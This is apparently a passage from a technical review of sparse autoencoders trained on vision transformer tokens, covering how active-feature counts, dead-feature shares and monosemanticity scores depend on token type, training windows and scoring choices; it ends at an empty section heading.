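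Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, did something similar with DINOv2-small, but with register and outlier tokens instead of class tokens. They scaled the registers, the outliers and the full set of tokens to an average squared norm of one, then trained a separate L1 autoencoder on each. The features for registers and outliers still fired slightly more often than those for the full set. Average norm cannot explain this difference, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of token type, because each autoencoder had its own dictionary and the specialised ones reconstructed their inputs less accurately.

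### Patch size and the centre of the image

A patch in ViT-B/32 covers four times as many pixels as one in ViT-B/16, so it may need more features to describe. This could contribute to the difference between the 300 to 700 active features that Joseph and colleagues found and PatchSAE's 149. But the studies also used different sparsity coefficients, training runs and layers, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of patch size. Patch size also cannot explain why the class token has a lower L0 than the patches of the same encoder. If L0 depended only on how much of the image a token can draw on, the class token would have the highest L0, because it can draw on the whole image.

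L0 also varies with patch position. Joseph and colleagues found that its average is higher at the centre of the grid than at the edges, from layer 0 through layer 11. They suggest that central patches hold more information, which fits how people take photographs, with the subject usually near the middle and often sky, floor or blurred background at the edges.

*A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders* gives related evidence from a different kind of autoencoder. It describes eight Top-K autoencoders for CLIP ViT-L/14, which have 65,536 features each and were trained on 1.2 billion tokens from 4.5 million images. All 257 tokens had 32 active features, so L0 could not be higher at the centre. Instead, central patches, which use more features when the number can vary, had higher reconstruction error throughout training.

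The same spatial pattern appears with two encoders and two training datasets. Vector length could still explain both results, because longer vectors get more features under an L1 penalty and produce larger squared errors under Top-K. Dividing each position's error by the variance at that position would remove the effect of length from the Top-K result. Cropping the images so that their subjects are off-centre would show whether the pattern depends on image content or grid position.

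### Top-K hides the difference, and BatchTopK only partly

Top-K fixes L0 in advance, for both patches and class tokens. Joseph and colleagues trained Top-K autoencoders with k = 64 on all the patches of CLIP ViT-B/32. The model card *CLIP Sparse Autoencoder Checkpoint* describes an autoencoder for class tokens only, at layer 11 of a CLIP ViT-B/32, whose L0 is also 64. Any difference in how hard the two kinds of token are to represent appears in the reconstruction error instead of in L0.

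BatchTopK fixes the average number of active features per token over a batch, so patches and class tokens in the same batch can still have different numbers. For example, a batch of 4,096 tokens from an encoder with 197 tokens per image contains about 21 class tokens. With k = 32, the batch has 131,072 activations in total. If each class token had 1,000 active features, about 110,000 activations would remain for the patches, or 27 each. The average would still be 32, as it would if each class token had only two active features.

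The allocation also depends on vector length. A token with a longer vector tends to have larger activations, so BatchTopK keeps more of them. Replacing an L1 penalty with BatchTopK therefore does not remove the effect of vector length on L0 when a batch contains different kinds of tokens.

When each token type has its own autoencoder, patches and class tokens no longer compete for active features, and k sets the average number of active features for each type. Gu and colleagues trained separate autoencoders for DINOv3 with k = 32 for both types, so L0 is 32 in both cases. The average feature fires on 0.2% of patches in the patch autoencoder and on 0.8% of class tokens in the class-token autoencoder, but this difference also comes from the settings, because the patch dictionary is four times as large. They took the patches from the second-last layer and the class tokens from the last, which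 would make their content harder to compare even if L0 were free to vary.

*Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate BatchTopK autoencoder on class tokens from each of many combinations of layer and stage of the transformer's training. Average L0 on each autoencoder's training data is again set in advance, so it cannot show whether the class token becomes denser with depth. The paper also applied each autoencoder to other layers and stages to see whether its features survived. With a fixed threshold, L0 could change in that test, but a change might come from a poor fit as well as from richer content.

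Gu and colleagues set the average L0 of their DINOv3 autoencoders in advance, so these autoencoders cannot show whether patches and the class token have nearly equal numbers of active features in later DINO models, as they do in Prisma's DINO table. An L1 autoencoder trained on rescaled vectors could show this, and so could a Top-K autoencoder if its reconstruction error were reported separately for each token type.

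Comparing patches and the class token at equal explained variance can mislead when a few very large activations dominate. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* gives an extreme example from a language model, Qwen-2.5-7B. Its autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% unexplained once the largest direction of variation was excluded. If only one token type has such a direction, the two autoencoders could have the same explained variance but very different quality.

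### What happens when L0 is divided by patches or words

Prisma proposes dividing L0 by the number of patches, or by a number of text tokens, to make images and text more comparable. Whether this makes sense depends on what L0 counts.

L0 for patches is already an average per patch. Dividing it by the number of patches again gives a number that has no clear meaning and falls as the grid becomes finer. An L0 of 500 becomes 10.2 with 49 patches, 2.6 with 196 and 0.5 with 1,024, although every patch has 500 active features in each case. If the numerator is the sum over all patches in an image, dividing by the number of patches correctly gives the ordinary L0.

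Prisma's class token has 1,189 active features at layer 11, or about 24 per patch when divided by the image's 49 patches. This resembles typical figures for language models, but the class token's features belong to the whole-image vector, not to individual patches. The same token would also appear sparser in an encoder with a finer grid, because its feature count would be divided by more patches.

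Dividing an image's active entries by text tokens requires an assumption about how many tokens of text correspond to the image. An image with 49 patches and an L0 of 500 per patch has 24,500 active entries. That is 2,450 per text token with a ten-token caption and 49 per text token with a 500-token description. Active entries per token of description is a coherent unit, but the choice of description can make the image look much denser than text or about as dense.

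Prisma also reports an L0 of 122,631 for an autoencoder on the CLIP encoder behind Kandinsky, an image generator, and divides it by 256 patches to get 479. But Daujotas (2024), in *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, trained this autoencoder on a single embedding of 1,280 numbers per image. There were no separate patch counts to average, so 479 is not an L0 per patch, although it looks like an ordinary one.

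The undivided figure of 122,631 active features per image also cannot be right for the data that Daujotas used. Only about 58,000 of the dictionary's 163,840 features were active on any of the 1.4 million ImageNet embeddings, less than half the number that the figure would require for a single embedding. The figure is 75% of the dictionary, whereas Lim and colleagues' autoencoder with no sparsity penalty used about 27% of its 65,536 features. Daujotas did not state an L0, and a reader asked for it in the comments. Prisma distributes an adapted copy of the autoencoder, and the adaptation or mismatched inputs might have activated features that were inactive in the original. The figure might also be a sum over many vectors. Until someone repeats the measurement, it is not usable as an L0 for images.

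### Are images really less sparse than text?

Joseph and colleagues compared their patch figures with an average L0 of 20 to 50 per token in autoencoders for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They reported that CLIP's patches have 3 to 14 times as many active features, but their stated ranges give between 6 times (300 against 50) and 35 times (700 against 20). Both sets of figures are in features per token, so they can be compared directly.

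The comparison with GPT-2 shows only that one set of autoencoders is denser than another, not how many features an image patch needs, because developers chose how sparse to make both sets. In the MLP output of layer 0, Joseph and colleagues' strong-penalty autoencoder has an L0 of 57, close to the GPT-2 range, and explains 89% of the variance. Their Top-K autoencoders use 64 features per patch and explain 68% to 83% of the variance in the residual stream. Across the autoencoders in this section, L0 for CLIP patches ranges from 32 to almost 2,000.

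A commenter on Daujotas's post, who had trained autoencoders on language models, pointed out that explained variance means little without the L0 that achieved it. In the commenter's experiments on models with 512 numbers per token, features looked most monosemantic at an L0 of 20 to 100. A fair comparison between images and text would therefore plot reconstruction quality against L0 across the full range for both, with dictionaries of similar relative size, and compare the L0 each needs to reach the same quality. Joseph and colleagues give several points on such a curve for CLIP but only the average L0 for GPT-2.

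Even matched curves would compare different kinds of units, word pieces and image patches. Word pieces recur across texts, whereas the grid sets patch boundaries regardless of what the image shows, so one patch can contain parts of several objects. Counting the distinct features in a whole image and in a whole passage of text would make the comparison depend less on how each is divided, although researchers would still have to choose the passage's length.

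Prisma suggests that patches may have more active features because visual data lack the power law of language, in which a few words are very common and most are rare. *REDI* (2026), a method for reducing the number of patch tokens in DINOv3, provides some evidence against this. It assigns each patch to one of 512 "visual words", which are clusters of similar vectors, and the frequencies of these words have a heavy tail much like word frequencies in text. Because each patch gets exactly one visual word, these frequencies show how common each kind of patch is, not how many features are active in it. The heavy tail still makes the lack of a power law an unlikely reason for high L0, at least in DINOv3.

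## How does the unit of counting change the share of dead features?

Counting patches and counting images give the same dead features if both counts cover every patch of the same images, because a feature that fires on even one patch has a positive rate under either count. The results can differ if one count uses class tokens instead. They can also differ if the samples are matched by number of tokens, because 50,000 tokens may come from 50,000 images or from about 255, depending on how many are taken from each image.

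### Three claims behind the word "dead"

"Dead" can mean that a feature never activated on a test sample. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, test trained autoencoders on 100,000 held-out examples. They chose this number because the share of dead features levels off at about that point in models of language, images, proteins and genomes.

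During training, the same paper counts a feature as dead if it has not fired for 256,000 examples. Because the autoencoder's weights are still changing, a feature can be counted as dead, start firing again and later be counted as dead once more.

A feature can also fire on patches but never on the class token. It is alive when all tokens are counted, but someone who runs the autoencoder only on class tokens would call it dead. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) reports that 100% of features are alive in its all-token autoencoder for layer 2 of CLIP ViT-B/32, where the average class token has only about ten active features. The features' firing rates on class tokens add up to that average, so at most 1,011 of the 49,152 features can fire on more than 1% of class tokens. The rest, at least 98% of the dictionary, fire there rarely or never, and the 100% alive share can't be used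 to tell how many never do.

### What zero firings can rule out

If a feature fires at rate r, the chance that it never fires in n independent tokens is (1 − r)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−rn). This chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so a feature that never fires in n tokens has a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on its firing rate.

For 50,000 images with one class token each, the bound is 6 in 100,000. At 196 patches per image, the same images provide 9.8 million patches, which lowers the nominal bound by a factor of 196, to about 3 in 10 million.

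That gain is real only if patches are independent, and patches from one image usually are not. If none of M images activates the feature, the upper bound on its per-image rate q is 3/M. The per-patch rate is q times coverage v, so its bound is 3v/M. For a feature that occupies one patch in each image where it appears, this equals the nominal bound. For a feature that fills half the image, it is 3 in 100,000, or 98 times the nominal bound. A feature that never fired has no measured coverage, so the researcher cannot tell which bound applies.

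The bound also applies to one feature at a time. If all 49,152 features in a dictionary had a class-token rate of 6 in 100,000, about 2,450 of them would, by chance, never fire on the class token in a sample of 50,000 images.

Rare features can be worth finding. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025), one of the most interpretable features responds to a raised half of the diaphragm and fires on 159 of 500,000 token positions. If those positions were independent, a sample of 5,000 positions would miss it about 20% of the time. The paper found no correlation between how often a feature fires and how interpretable it is.

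The detection limit also explains why Gu and colleagues find as many almost-dead features as dead ones for each encoder on three smaller datasets of birds and cars, but not on ImageNet. They call a feature almost dead if its frequency is below 10⁻⁷. On ImageNet, their DINOv3 patch autoencoder has 55 dead and 166 almost-dead features out of 16,384, and their SigLIP 2 autoencoder has 231 dead and 600 almost-dead features.

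In a sample of fewer than 10 million patches, a single firing puts a feature above the 10⁻⁷ cut-off for almost-dead features. ImageNet's 50,000 validation images have 12.8 million patches at 256 per image, so one firing is a frequency of 7.8 × 10⁻⁸ and two are 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. If Gu and colleagues used the whole validation set, their almost-dead features are those that fired at most once.

The same arithmetic shows that the frequencies are per patch, since a per-image frequency between zero and 10⁻⁷ would require more than 10 million images. The 1% cut-off for dense features in the same table is therefore also per patch, but elsewhere in the paper Gu and colleagues exclude features as dense if they are active on more than 0.1% of images.

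### How many images a training window covers

Gao and colleagues used a window of 10 million tokens for language models. In a vision encoder, the number of images this window covers depends on which tokens the autoencoder is trained on. It covers 10 million images, or nearly eight passes over ImageNet, if the autoencoder is trained on class tokens, but only about 51,000 images if it is trained on all patches of each image in turn, at 196 patches per image.

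Suppose a concept appears in one image in 100,000. The class-token window would contain about 100 examples of it. The patch window would contain none about 60% of the time, and in those cases the training software would label a working feature dead. With the 256,000-example window of Simon and colleagues, the software would label a patch feature dead after only about 1,300 images without an activation.

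The order of the tokens also affects how many features are counted as dead. Gu and colleagues shuffle patches before training to reduce correlations between neighbours. After a complete shuffle of ImageNet's patches, a window of 10 million would include about eight patches from the average image and at least one from almost every image. A feature that fills whole images would fire many times within the window, but a feature that occupies one patch per image would be little more likely to fire than without the shuffle, because the window would still include only 4% of all patches.

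Gu and colleagues use a window of 100,000 tokens, a twentieth of the training data, for their class-token autoencoder. A window of 10 million tokens would have been five times as long as the training run, so no feature could have counted as dead.

### Live features by layer in Prisma

Joseph and colleagues trained separate autoencoders on class tokens, on patches and on both ("all-token"), for all twelve layers of the residual stream. The table gives the share of features that are alive, with the L1 coefficient in brackets where it varies widely. The all-token autoencoders use a coefficient of 10⁻⁵, except at layer 2, where they use 5 × 10⁻⁵.

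| Layer | Class token, L1 | Class token, Top-K | Patches only, L1 | All tokens, L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.33% (2 × 10⁻⁸) | 46.80% | 100% (10⁻¹²) | 100% |
| 1 | 2.82% (8 × 10⁻⁶) | 4.86% | 45.39% (3 × 10⁻¹¹) | 100% |
| 2 | 2.54% (9 × 10⁻⁸) | 5.50% | 97.93% (4 × 10⁻¹²) | 100% |
| 3 | 4.49% (10⁻⁸) | 5.21% | 100% (2 × 10⁻⁸) | 100% |
| 4 | 15.75% (9 × 10⁻⁸) | 6.81% | 100% (3 × 10⁻⁸) | 100% |
| 5 | 16.80% (10⁻⁷) | 21.89% | 100% (10⁻⁸) | 100% |
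| 6 | 29.46% (10⁻⁸) | 28.81% | 99.97% (10⁻⁸) | 100% |
| 7 | 51.68% (2 × 10⁻⁶) | 65.84% | 100% (10⁻⁸) | 100% |
| 8 | 82.07% (4 × 10⁻⁸) | 93.75% | 92.37% (3 × 10⁻⁸) | 100% |
| 9 | 93.68% (10⁻¹²) | 98.90% | 85.43% (9 × 10⁻⁸) | 100% |
| 10 | 99.98% (3 × 10⁻⁷) | 94.55% | 100% (10⁻⁴) | 99.99% |
| 11 | 99.996% (10⁻⁸) | 97.99% | 55.71% (3 × 10⁻⁷) | 99.99% |

The share of alive features in the class-token autoencoders rises from 2.82% at layer 1 to 99.996% at layer 11 with an L1 penalty, and from 4.86% to 97.99% with Top-K. In the patch-only autoencoders, the share is high in most middle layers but low at layers 1 and 11. Joseph and colleagues see these trends as complementary. In their account, the class token builds up a global representation in deeper layers, while patches use fewer features because their information moves to the class token.

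### Does information leave the patches?

Differences in the L1 coefficient do not explain the class-token trend, although the coefficients vary by a factor of eight million among the class-token autoencoders. Layers 3, 6 and 11 share a coefficient of 10⁻⁸, yet their alive shares are 4.49%, 29.46% and 99.996%. The Top-K autoencoders, which have no L1 penalty, show the same rise after layer 0.

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found the same trend in another encoder, DeiT-III, which was trained on ImageNet's labels. Zhang trained class-token autoencoders with identical settings after five of its twelve blocks. The share of features that were alive was 0.07% at block 3, 0.15% at block 5, 0.79% at block 7, 11.3% at block 9 and 14.1% at block 11.

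The direction of the trend is therefore well supported, but the share of dead features depends heavily on the encoder and the training. Near the output, almost all features are alive in Prisma, compared with about one in seven in Zhang's autoencoder, even though Zhang's dictionary is half the size. Zhang trained for longer, with three passes over ImageNet in batches of 32, or about 120,000 updates. Joseph and colleagues trained the Prisma autoencoders for one pass with a batch size of 4,096. If that size counts tokens, their class-token autoencoders had only about 313 updates, 200 of them during a warm-up period with a reduced learning rate. Some of their features may be alive because training ended before they could die.

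The evidence for a decline on patches is much weaker. It comes from layers 8, 9 and 11, but 100% of the features in layer 10 are alive. Layer 10 also has by far the strongest penalty in the column and a much lower L0, so its autoencoder is hardly comparable with those of the neighbouring layers. If the penalty were causing patch features to die, layer 10 should have had the most dead ones. The low figure at layer 1 also doesn't fit a steady loss of information.

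The all-token autoencoders raise a more direct objection to the idea that only 55.71% of features can be alive on patches. Patches make up 49 of every 50 tokens in their training data, yet 99.99% of their features are alive at layer 11. If the limit were real, about 44% of the dictionary would have to fire only on class tokens. Joseph and colleagues could check this by running the existing all-token autoencoder on patches alone.

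Attention can copy information from the patches to the class token without removing it from the patches. The fall at layer 11 may instead occur because nothing later in CLIP uses the patches' final vectors.

The amount of training data also affects comparisons between columns. One pass over ImageNet yields 1.28 million class tokens and about 63 million patches in this encoder. A patch autoencoder could have fewer dead features because it is trained on more data, but the amount of data cannot explain the rise within the class-token columns, where every layer had the same number of vectors. Training on one random patch per image would make the number of patches equal to the number of class tokens, with no two patches from the same image.

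### When class tokens barely vary

If early class tokens are nearly constant, there is little variation for features to capture. At block 3 of DeiT-III, Zhang found that an average of 16 active features per image explained 99.98% of the variance. About 17 of the 24,576 features (0.07%) were alive, so almost every live feature was active on almost every image. At block 5, about 37 features were alive, and an average of 31 were active per image.

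Prisma's L1 autoencoders show a milder version of this. At layer 2, about 1,250 features are alive and the average class token has 712 active, so a typical live feature fires on more than half of all images. Deeper layers have many more live features, and each is far more selective. At layer 11, a typical live feature fires on 0.8% of images.

Simon and colleagues explain how low variation can leave features dead before training begins. Write μ for the average activation vector and w for a feature's encoder weights. While the learned offsets are still zero, the feature's value before the activation function is

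w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

Only the second term depends on the image. If μ is large, no image can bring the sum above zero when μ points away from w, and the feature fires on every image when μ points the same way as w.

They measure the imbalance with γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ holds the standard deviation of each number in the vector. With random weights, a ReLU autoencoder should start with a dead share of

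Φ(−C/γ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and C depends on the number of test examples. For 100,000 examples, C is 4.26, and the formula gives almost no dead features at γ = 1, about 20% at γ = 5 and 34% at γ = 10. The share cannot exceed 50%, because half of all random directions point towards the mean. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, including several DINOv2 and DINOv3 encoders, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the initial share of dead features.

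A larger sample helps little with these features. Under the formula, at γ = 10, increasing the sample from 10,000 to a million examples reduces the expected dead share only from about 35% to 32%. The 3/n rule is useful for features that fire rarely, but most features in this group cannot fire at all.

With Top-K, a feature with a positive value is still dead if it never ranks among the k largest. When γ is high, the same few features rank highest on every image, and the initial dead share approaches 1 − k/n, where n is now the dictionary size. For Prisma's class-token autoencoders, with 64 active features out of 49,152, the approximation gives about 98% at γ = 5. The observed 93% to 95% in layers 1 to 4 would fit a large γ, but nobody has reported γ for these class tokens, and training can revive features. It is unclear why 46.80% of Top-K features are alive in layer 0 but only 4.33% of L1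 features are, on the same tokens.

In the first four layers, between 95% and 97% of the L1 autoencoders' features are dead, well above the 50% that a large mean can cause in a ReLU autoencoder at the start of training. Many of these features must have died during training. Simon and colleagues found that large learning rates and strong sparsity penalties can both kill features, but most of the penalties here are tiny. Nearly constant inputs would make such deaths more likely, because an update that pushes a feature below zero on one image will do the same on almost every other image.

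Developers can subtract a large mean by setting the autoencoder's offset b to the centre of the activations before training. In ESM3, a protein model, this cut the initial share of dead features from 83% to nearly zero. Centring does not help if the remaining variation lies in very few directions. In Evo1, a genome model, four of 4,096 directions contain 99% of the variance, and 73% of features were still dead at the start of training despite centring. The early layers of the largest DINOv3 encoder have a less severe form of the same problem.

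*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) found a similar relationship in the language model Llama-3.1-8B, with more dead features where activations varied along fewer effective directions. Attention outputs had more dead features than the residual stream at three dictionary sizes and three levels of sparsity.

Simon and colleagues eliminated the remaining dead features by whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. On early class tokens, this would also magnify very small differences between images. The resulting features might be alive without describing anything the encoder uses.

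### A dictionary with no dead features

The best early example of a misleadingly low count of dead features comes from an autoencoder that Hugo Fry trained in 2024 on the class token at a late layer of CLIP ViT-L/14. Fry chose the class token so that the features would be about the whole image. None of the 65,536 features was dead over 524,288 images, and an average image activated 26 of them. Lim and colleagues took most of their settings from this autoencoder.

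Fry then plotted each feature's frequency, its mean activation and its label entropy, which is high when activations are spread over many ImageNet classes. The features formed two clusters, and almost all were in the one with very low frequencies and weak activations. The features in that cluster fired on images with no apparent common theme. Their encoder directions were also nearly parallel, so thousands of dictionary entries amounted to one feature.

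A second autoencoder, a quarter of the size, had the same two clusters. One image activated 6,458 of the autoencoder's 16,384 features, although the average was again about 26. If those features fired on no other image, removing that image would raise the dead share by 39 percentage points. Standard detection limits don't reflect this sensitivity to a single image, because they apply to each feature separately.

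Fry suspected that the training data caused the dead features. CLIP learned from a far broader collection of images than ImageNet, where 118 of the 1,000 classes are dogs, so a few features may be enough to reconstruct its activations on ImageNet. Changing which tokens the autoencoder is trained on does not remove the problem. Lim and colleagues found a cluster of rare, weak features in both their class-token and all-token autoencoders, and many of those with high label entropy were uninterpretable.

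"Alive" is a weak standard because a feature meets it by firing once, whatever it responds to. Features that fire on every image also count as alive, including most of the 17 live features at block 3 of DeiT-III. Varma and colleagues found nearly all features alive in each of their DINOv2 autoencoders, including the one trained only on registers, but most of those features rarely fired.

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure, the share of features that are neither dead nor duplicates of another feature. Fry's dictionary has no dead features but would score badly on this measure. Duplicates matter whichever unit is counted, because two parallel features fire on the same patches and images.

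A high dead share can also be harmless. Zhang's class-token autoencoder for the original DeiT-III had 85.9% of its features dead at block 11 and explained 99.25% of the variance. After Zhang pruned 70% of DeiT-III's weights and retrained it, an autoencoder with the same settings had only 68.3% of its features dead but explained less of the variance, 94.06%. The first autoencoder may have needed fewer features.

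### What auxiliary losses do to the count

A dead feature contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the ordinary loss gives its encoder weights no gradient and cannot revive it. Developers add auxiliary losses to provide a gradient. Ghost gradients, which Joseph, Lim and Fry all used, pass a training signal through a reconstruction made from the dead features. AuxK, from Gao and colleagues, uses the dead features with the largest values to build an estimate ê of the error that the live features leave, e = x − x̂, and adds a multiple of ‖e − ê‖² to the loss.

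The share of features alive after such training depends on both the encoder's activations and how much the training helped keep features alive. So although nearly all features in Prisma's all-token dictionaries are alive, this is not evidence that CLIP represents 49,152 separate things in each layer.

AuxK helps only to a limited extent, because it also applies ReLU and so sends no gradient to a feature whose value is negative on every input. Simon and colleagues found that it mainly stops further features from dying while others revive. At a middle layer of ESM3, about 75% of features were dead at the end of ordinary training, about 25% with AuxK and almost none with centring. In the worst models, at least 75% of features were dead even with AuxK. Zhang also used AuxK, and most of the class-token features still died.

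AuxK acts only on features that the training software has already labelled dead, so the choice of window affects the trained autoencoder as well as the count of dead features. A developer who copies a window of 10 million tokens from a language model to a class-token autoencoder may unintentionally disable AuxK. Three passes over ImageNet provide only 3.8 million class tokens, so no feature could be inactive for long enough to be labelled dead. With patches, at 196 per image, training would reach 10 million tokens within the first 4% of one pass.

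## Does a feature look more monosemantic when it is scored on whole images?

Scoring on whole images can make a feature look more or less monosemantic, depending on the feature. The usual scores give each image one activation and one description, then measure how similar the descriptions of the activating images are. They don't account for where in the image the feature is active. A feature for a small part that occurs in many kinds of scene can therefore look less monosemantic than it is, while a feature for a background can score well because the same kind of object happens to be in front of it in every picture.

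### Scores that use class labels

Lim and colleagues compute label entropy, the measure of spread over ImageNet's classes that Fry also used, from each feature's reference images. If S(c) is the feature's total activation on the reference images of class c, then

P(c) = S(c) / (sum of S over all classes)

entropy = −(sum of P(c) × log P(c) over all classes)

The entropy is zero if all reference images have the same label. For k images, its maximum is log k, which it reaches when every image has a different label and the activations are equal. The entropy is measured over whole images because each image has one label, however many things it shows.

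High entropy alone does not prove that a feature is polysemantic. Among the features that Lim and colleagues could interpret, those with low entropy tended to represent a specific class, while one with higher entropy represented a style its images shared. The entropy formula also treats two breeds of terrier as no more alike than a terrier and a teapot. Lim and colleagues therefore also look at the standard deviation of the labels, since ImageNet organises its classes according to WordNet's hierarchy of nouns.

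Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, use this hierarchy more directly. For a feature that activates on a set C of ImageNet classes, they find the narrowest WordNet category h that contains all of C, called the lowest common hypernym (LCH). If L(h) is the set of all ImageNet classes in that category, then

coverage = |C| / |L(h)|

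LCH height = average distance in the hierarchy from the classes in C up to h

This coverage is a share of classes, not of the patches that a feature fills. A feature that activates on every whale class and nothing else has a coverage of 1. If it also activates on teapots, the narrowest common category may contain most of ImageNet, and the coverage drops to almost 0. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that one stray class can lower a coherent feature's coverage too much. A feature that activates on a single class automatically gets a coverage of 1, so they read coverage together with height.

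Olson and colleagues trained autoencoders on the class tokens of all 40 layers of a DINOv2 encoder. Of 491,520 features, 479 (about one in a thousand) had a coverage above 0.99. Only six of an equal number of random vectors did, and none of the encoder's 61,440 original dimensions did. At layer 36, 90 features exactly matched categories that each span several classes, including whales, woodwind instruments and warships. A class-token activation has no location, so they used a separate attribution method to check that the image regions behind the whale feature contained whales.

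### The Monosemanticity Score

Labels are no help for a concept that ImageNet does not name. Pach, Karthik and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, replaced them with image similarity. They rescale a feature's activations over a large set of images so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Call the result a(n) for image n. A separate encoder, usually DINOv2, turns each image into an embedding, and s(n, m) is the cosine similarity of the embeddings of images n and m. The Monosemanticity Score (MS) is a weighted average over all pairs of different images:

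MS = (sum of a(n) × a(m) × s(n, m)) / (sum of a(n) × a(m))

A pair of images has a large weight only if the feature is strongly active on both. The autoencoders in the main experiments use the class token of CLIP ViT-L/14, taken after four different layers or after the final projection. For encoders without a class token, Pach and colleagues used two random tokens per image, but the formula still compares embeddings of whole images.

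The table shows results for CLIP's final projection, with an average of about 20 active features per image. Matryoshka autoencoders are a variant that reconstructs the input several times, from nested parts of the dictionary. The averages come from the preprint of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025).

| Autoencoder | Features per dimension of the vector | Highest MS | Average MS |
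|---|---|---|---|
| None (original dimensions) | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| BatchTopK | 1 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| BatchTopK | 4 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Matryoshka | 1 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| Matryoshka | 4 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Matryoshka | 64 | 1.00 | 0.13 |

Even a dictionary no larger than the original vector raises the scores, and about 90% of its features score higher than the original dimensions. Stricter sparsity raises scores further but reduces reconstruction accuracy. A Matryoshka autoencoder explains 31% of the variance with one active feature per image, compared with 75% with 50.

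The highest score keeps rising with dictionary size, while the average peaks and then falls. Rare features probably explain part of this. If a feature fires on exactly two images, its MS is the similarity of those two, so a score close to 1 may come from a single pair of near-duplicates. A pair of unrelated images can give a score below zero, and the lowest scores in the largest dictionaries are about −0.1.

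### What people confirmed

To compare MS with human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two features and asked which set looked more similar and more focused on the same thing. The 71 participants judged 1,000 pairs of features, with three answers per pair. The majority chose the feature with the higher MS in 82.8% of pairs. Agreement rose from 56.6% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 to 100% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

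The headline figure gives equal weight to all differences in MS between 0 and 0.9, but in a real dictionary most differences are small. In the BatchTopK dictionary with four features per dimension, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.17, so two features picked at random differ by at most 0.2 on average. When two features differed by 0.1 to 0.2, people agreed with MS 66% of the time.

Participants also saw whole images, with no indication of where a feature was active. Their answers are good evidence that MS measures how similar the top images look, but they cannot show whether the feature responds to what makes those images similar.

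### The score depends on the encoder that judges similarity

A feature that is equally active on every image has an MS equal to the average similarity of all image pairs. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies the score to models of geographic locations, calls this the uniform level and recommends reporting it alongside the score. The average MS of CLIP's original dimensions is 0.0135 with DINOv2 embeddings and 0.48 with embeddings from a smaller CLIP, but both numbers probably reflect the same lack of selectivity.

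Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, found the same effect with other encoders. The average similarity between two images was 0.07 in DINOv3, 0.33 in BLIP2 and 0.52 in CLIP, and MS rose in the same order whichever model they were explaining.

Subtracting the uniform level from each score and dividing by 1 minus that level makes the scores easier to compare. The BatchTopK dictionary with four features per dimension has an average MS of 0.19 when measured with DINOv2 and 0.61 when measured with CLIP. After the adjustment, the averages are about 0.18 and 0.25.

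Another useful baseline is an autoencoder whose decoder stays frozen during training. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, it reached 83% to 87% of the trained autoencoders' MS, measured above the uniform level. Most of the improvement over the original dimensions therefore did not require learned feature directions. It is unknown whether the same is true of CLIP's class token.

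Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that needs no second encoder. They list the features active on each image and measure the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of shared features by the number that appear in either list. A feature's score is the average overlap over pairs of images that activate it. They reason that a feature for bird wings should often occur together with features for beaks and feathers. The score thus rewards features that appear in a consistent context, and wheels do not.

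### A wheel and a lawn

Consider an invented wheel feature that is equally active on six photographs: two of cars, two of prams and two of buses. Suppose that two photographs of the same kind of vehicle have a similarity of 0.6 and two of different kinds have a similarity of 0.1. There are 15 pairs, of which three show the same kind, so

MS = (3 × 0.6 + 12 × 0.1) / 15 = 0.20

The label entropy is log 3, or 1.10 with natural logarithms. Both scores suggest a feature that mixes three things, although it responds only to wheels.

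Now take a grass feature whose six top images all show retrievers on lawns. If every pair of images has a similarity of 0.6, the MS is 0.60 and the entropy is zero. The feature is monosemantic, so a high score is appropriate, but someone looking for the shared concept would probably choose "retriever". A retriever feature with the same six activations would get the same scores. Any two features with equal activations per image get the same whole-image scores, even if they fire on different parts of the images.

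A mixed feature can also go undetected when it is scored on whole images. If a third feature fires on grass in three of the retriever photographs and on red collars in the other three, its MS is also 0.60.

We can rescore all three features by cropping each image to the active patches and comparing the crops. We assume a similarity of 0.7 between two crops of the same thing and 0.1 between two crops of different things.

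| Invented feature | Label entropy | MS on whole images | MS on crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels on cars, prams and buses | 1.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Grass under retrievers | 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Grass in three photographs, collars in three | 0 | 0.60 | 0.34 |

The crops show that the wheel feature is consistent and the mixed feature is not. The grass feature's score hardly changes, but the crops now show grass.

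The overlap score of Filus and Pokuciński would be wrong in the same ways as MS. Suppose each photograph has ten active features, and two similar photographs share six of them while two dissimilar ones share two. The wheel feature would then score 0.17 and the grass feature 0.43.

Another weakness of label entropy is that it depends on how finely the labels divide the images. If the six dogs belonged to six breeds, the grass feature's entropy would rise from zero to 1.79, the maximum for six images, although a person would still see six dogs on grass.

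### What cropping loses

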